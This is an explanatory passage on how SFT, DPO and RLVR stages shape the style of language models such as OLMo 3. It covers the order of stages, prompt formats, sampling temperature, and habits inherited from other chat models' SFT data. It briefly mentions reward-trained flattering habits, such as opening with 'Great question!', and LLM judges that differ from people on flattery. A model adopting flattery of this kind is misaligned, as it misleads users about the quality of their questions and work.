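Every full training route starts with SFT, followed by DPO and then RLVR. The order matters because earlier stages limit how much variety a later stage can remove and which habits it can add. DPO removed 23% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct models but only 4% from the Think models, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the Think models having little diversity left before DPO.

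The change in a style's frequency after a training stage can be a misleading measure of that stage's effect, because it depends on the order of the stages. Suppose 20% of a base model's answers contain lists, SFT multiplies the odds of a list by 16, and DPO multiplies them by 4. If SFT comes first, the share rises from 20% to 80% and then to 94%, so SFT adds 60 percentage points and DPO adds 14. If DPO comes first, the share rises from 20% to 50% and then to 94%, so DPO adds 30 points and SFT adds 44.

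The amount of training also differs greatly between stages. For OLMo 3 Instruct, SFT used about 2.2 million examples, DPO about 260,000 pairs and RLVR about 105,000 prompts. In all three studies, RLVR changed most measures of style less than the earlier stages did. This could be because of the reward, the smaller amount of data, or because RLVR came last. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces changed a great deal during its long reinforcement learning run, so the effect of a short final RLVR stage may not stay small in a longer one.

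Comparing later checkpoints with the base model is also difficult because the base model needs a different kind of prompt. Li and colleagues gave the base model only the story so far, but also instructed the other checkpoints to continue it in the same style and voice. They then tested the base model with a similar instruction added to its prompt as plain text. On matched *New Yorker* stories, this alone cut its variation in style from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70, compared with 0.52 for the SFT checkpoint. More than nine tenths of the apparent effect of SFT on this measure therefore came from the prompt. The instruction explained much less of the change in emotion. It slightly increased unevenness of theme, so it explained none of the fall in that measure. With the other two collections, it made little difference to any of the measures.

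The results also depend on sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. If a model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, it will pick the second word 2.5% of the time at a temperature of 0.6 and 14% at 1.2. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6, Qiu and colleagues used 1.0, and Li and colleagues used 1.2. Base models usually spread their probability over more words than trained models do, so a high temperature can make them especially erratic. That may be one reason the base OLMo's fiction varied in style six times as much as human fiction and expressed conflict in nearly half its sentences. The size of the fall from base to SFT would probably be different at a lower temperature.

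### Where the SFT examples come from

Tone is hard to trace to one training stage, mainly because SFT examples often come from other chat models. The Instruct version of OLMo 3 learned from answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had already trained on human preferences. Two models supplied examples for the Think version, and one of them was DeepSeek-R1, whose training included preference rewards.

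Suppose a preference reward taught GPT-4 to open with "Great question!" and its answers then became SFT examples for OLMo. OLMo would pick up the greeting during SFT, before its own preference training began, so someone comparing the stages would attribute it to SFT. Similarly, GPT-5.5 could learn to mention goblins from SFT data after a reward had taught an earlier model to do so. In both cases, the later model would learn the habit by imitation, but the habit would have started with a reward given to another model.

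Some of the preference pairs for OLMo 3 Instruct came from a GPT model's judgments, so a habit that first appears after DPO may reflect those judgments rather than human preferences. The tests of flattery showed that language models used as judges can differ sharply from people.

Comparing training stages can show that a model had a habit by a certain checkpoint, and that the next stage strengthened or weakened it under those training conditions. The OLMo and Tülu results show that SFT is a likely immediate source of many conventions, such as how an answer opens and closes, and that DPO reshapes those conventions and mutes conflict and surprise in fiction. They cannot show which reward first favored a habit. To separate the effect of imitation from preferences inherited from another chat model, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a base model on the same prompts, one with answers written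 by people and the other with answers from a chat model, and count the greetings in each copy's replies before any DPO.

None of the three studies measured hedging or flattery, or made the simpler counts that the published checkpoints allow. For example, repeating Juzek and Ward's count of "nuanced" on each OLMo checkpoint would show when the word became common, but not whether it had entered the SFT examples from a model trained on preferences.
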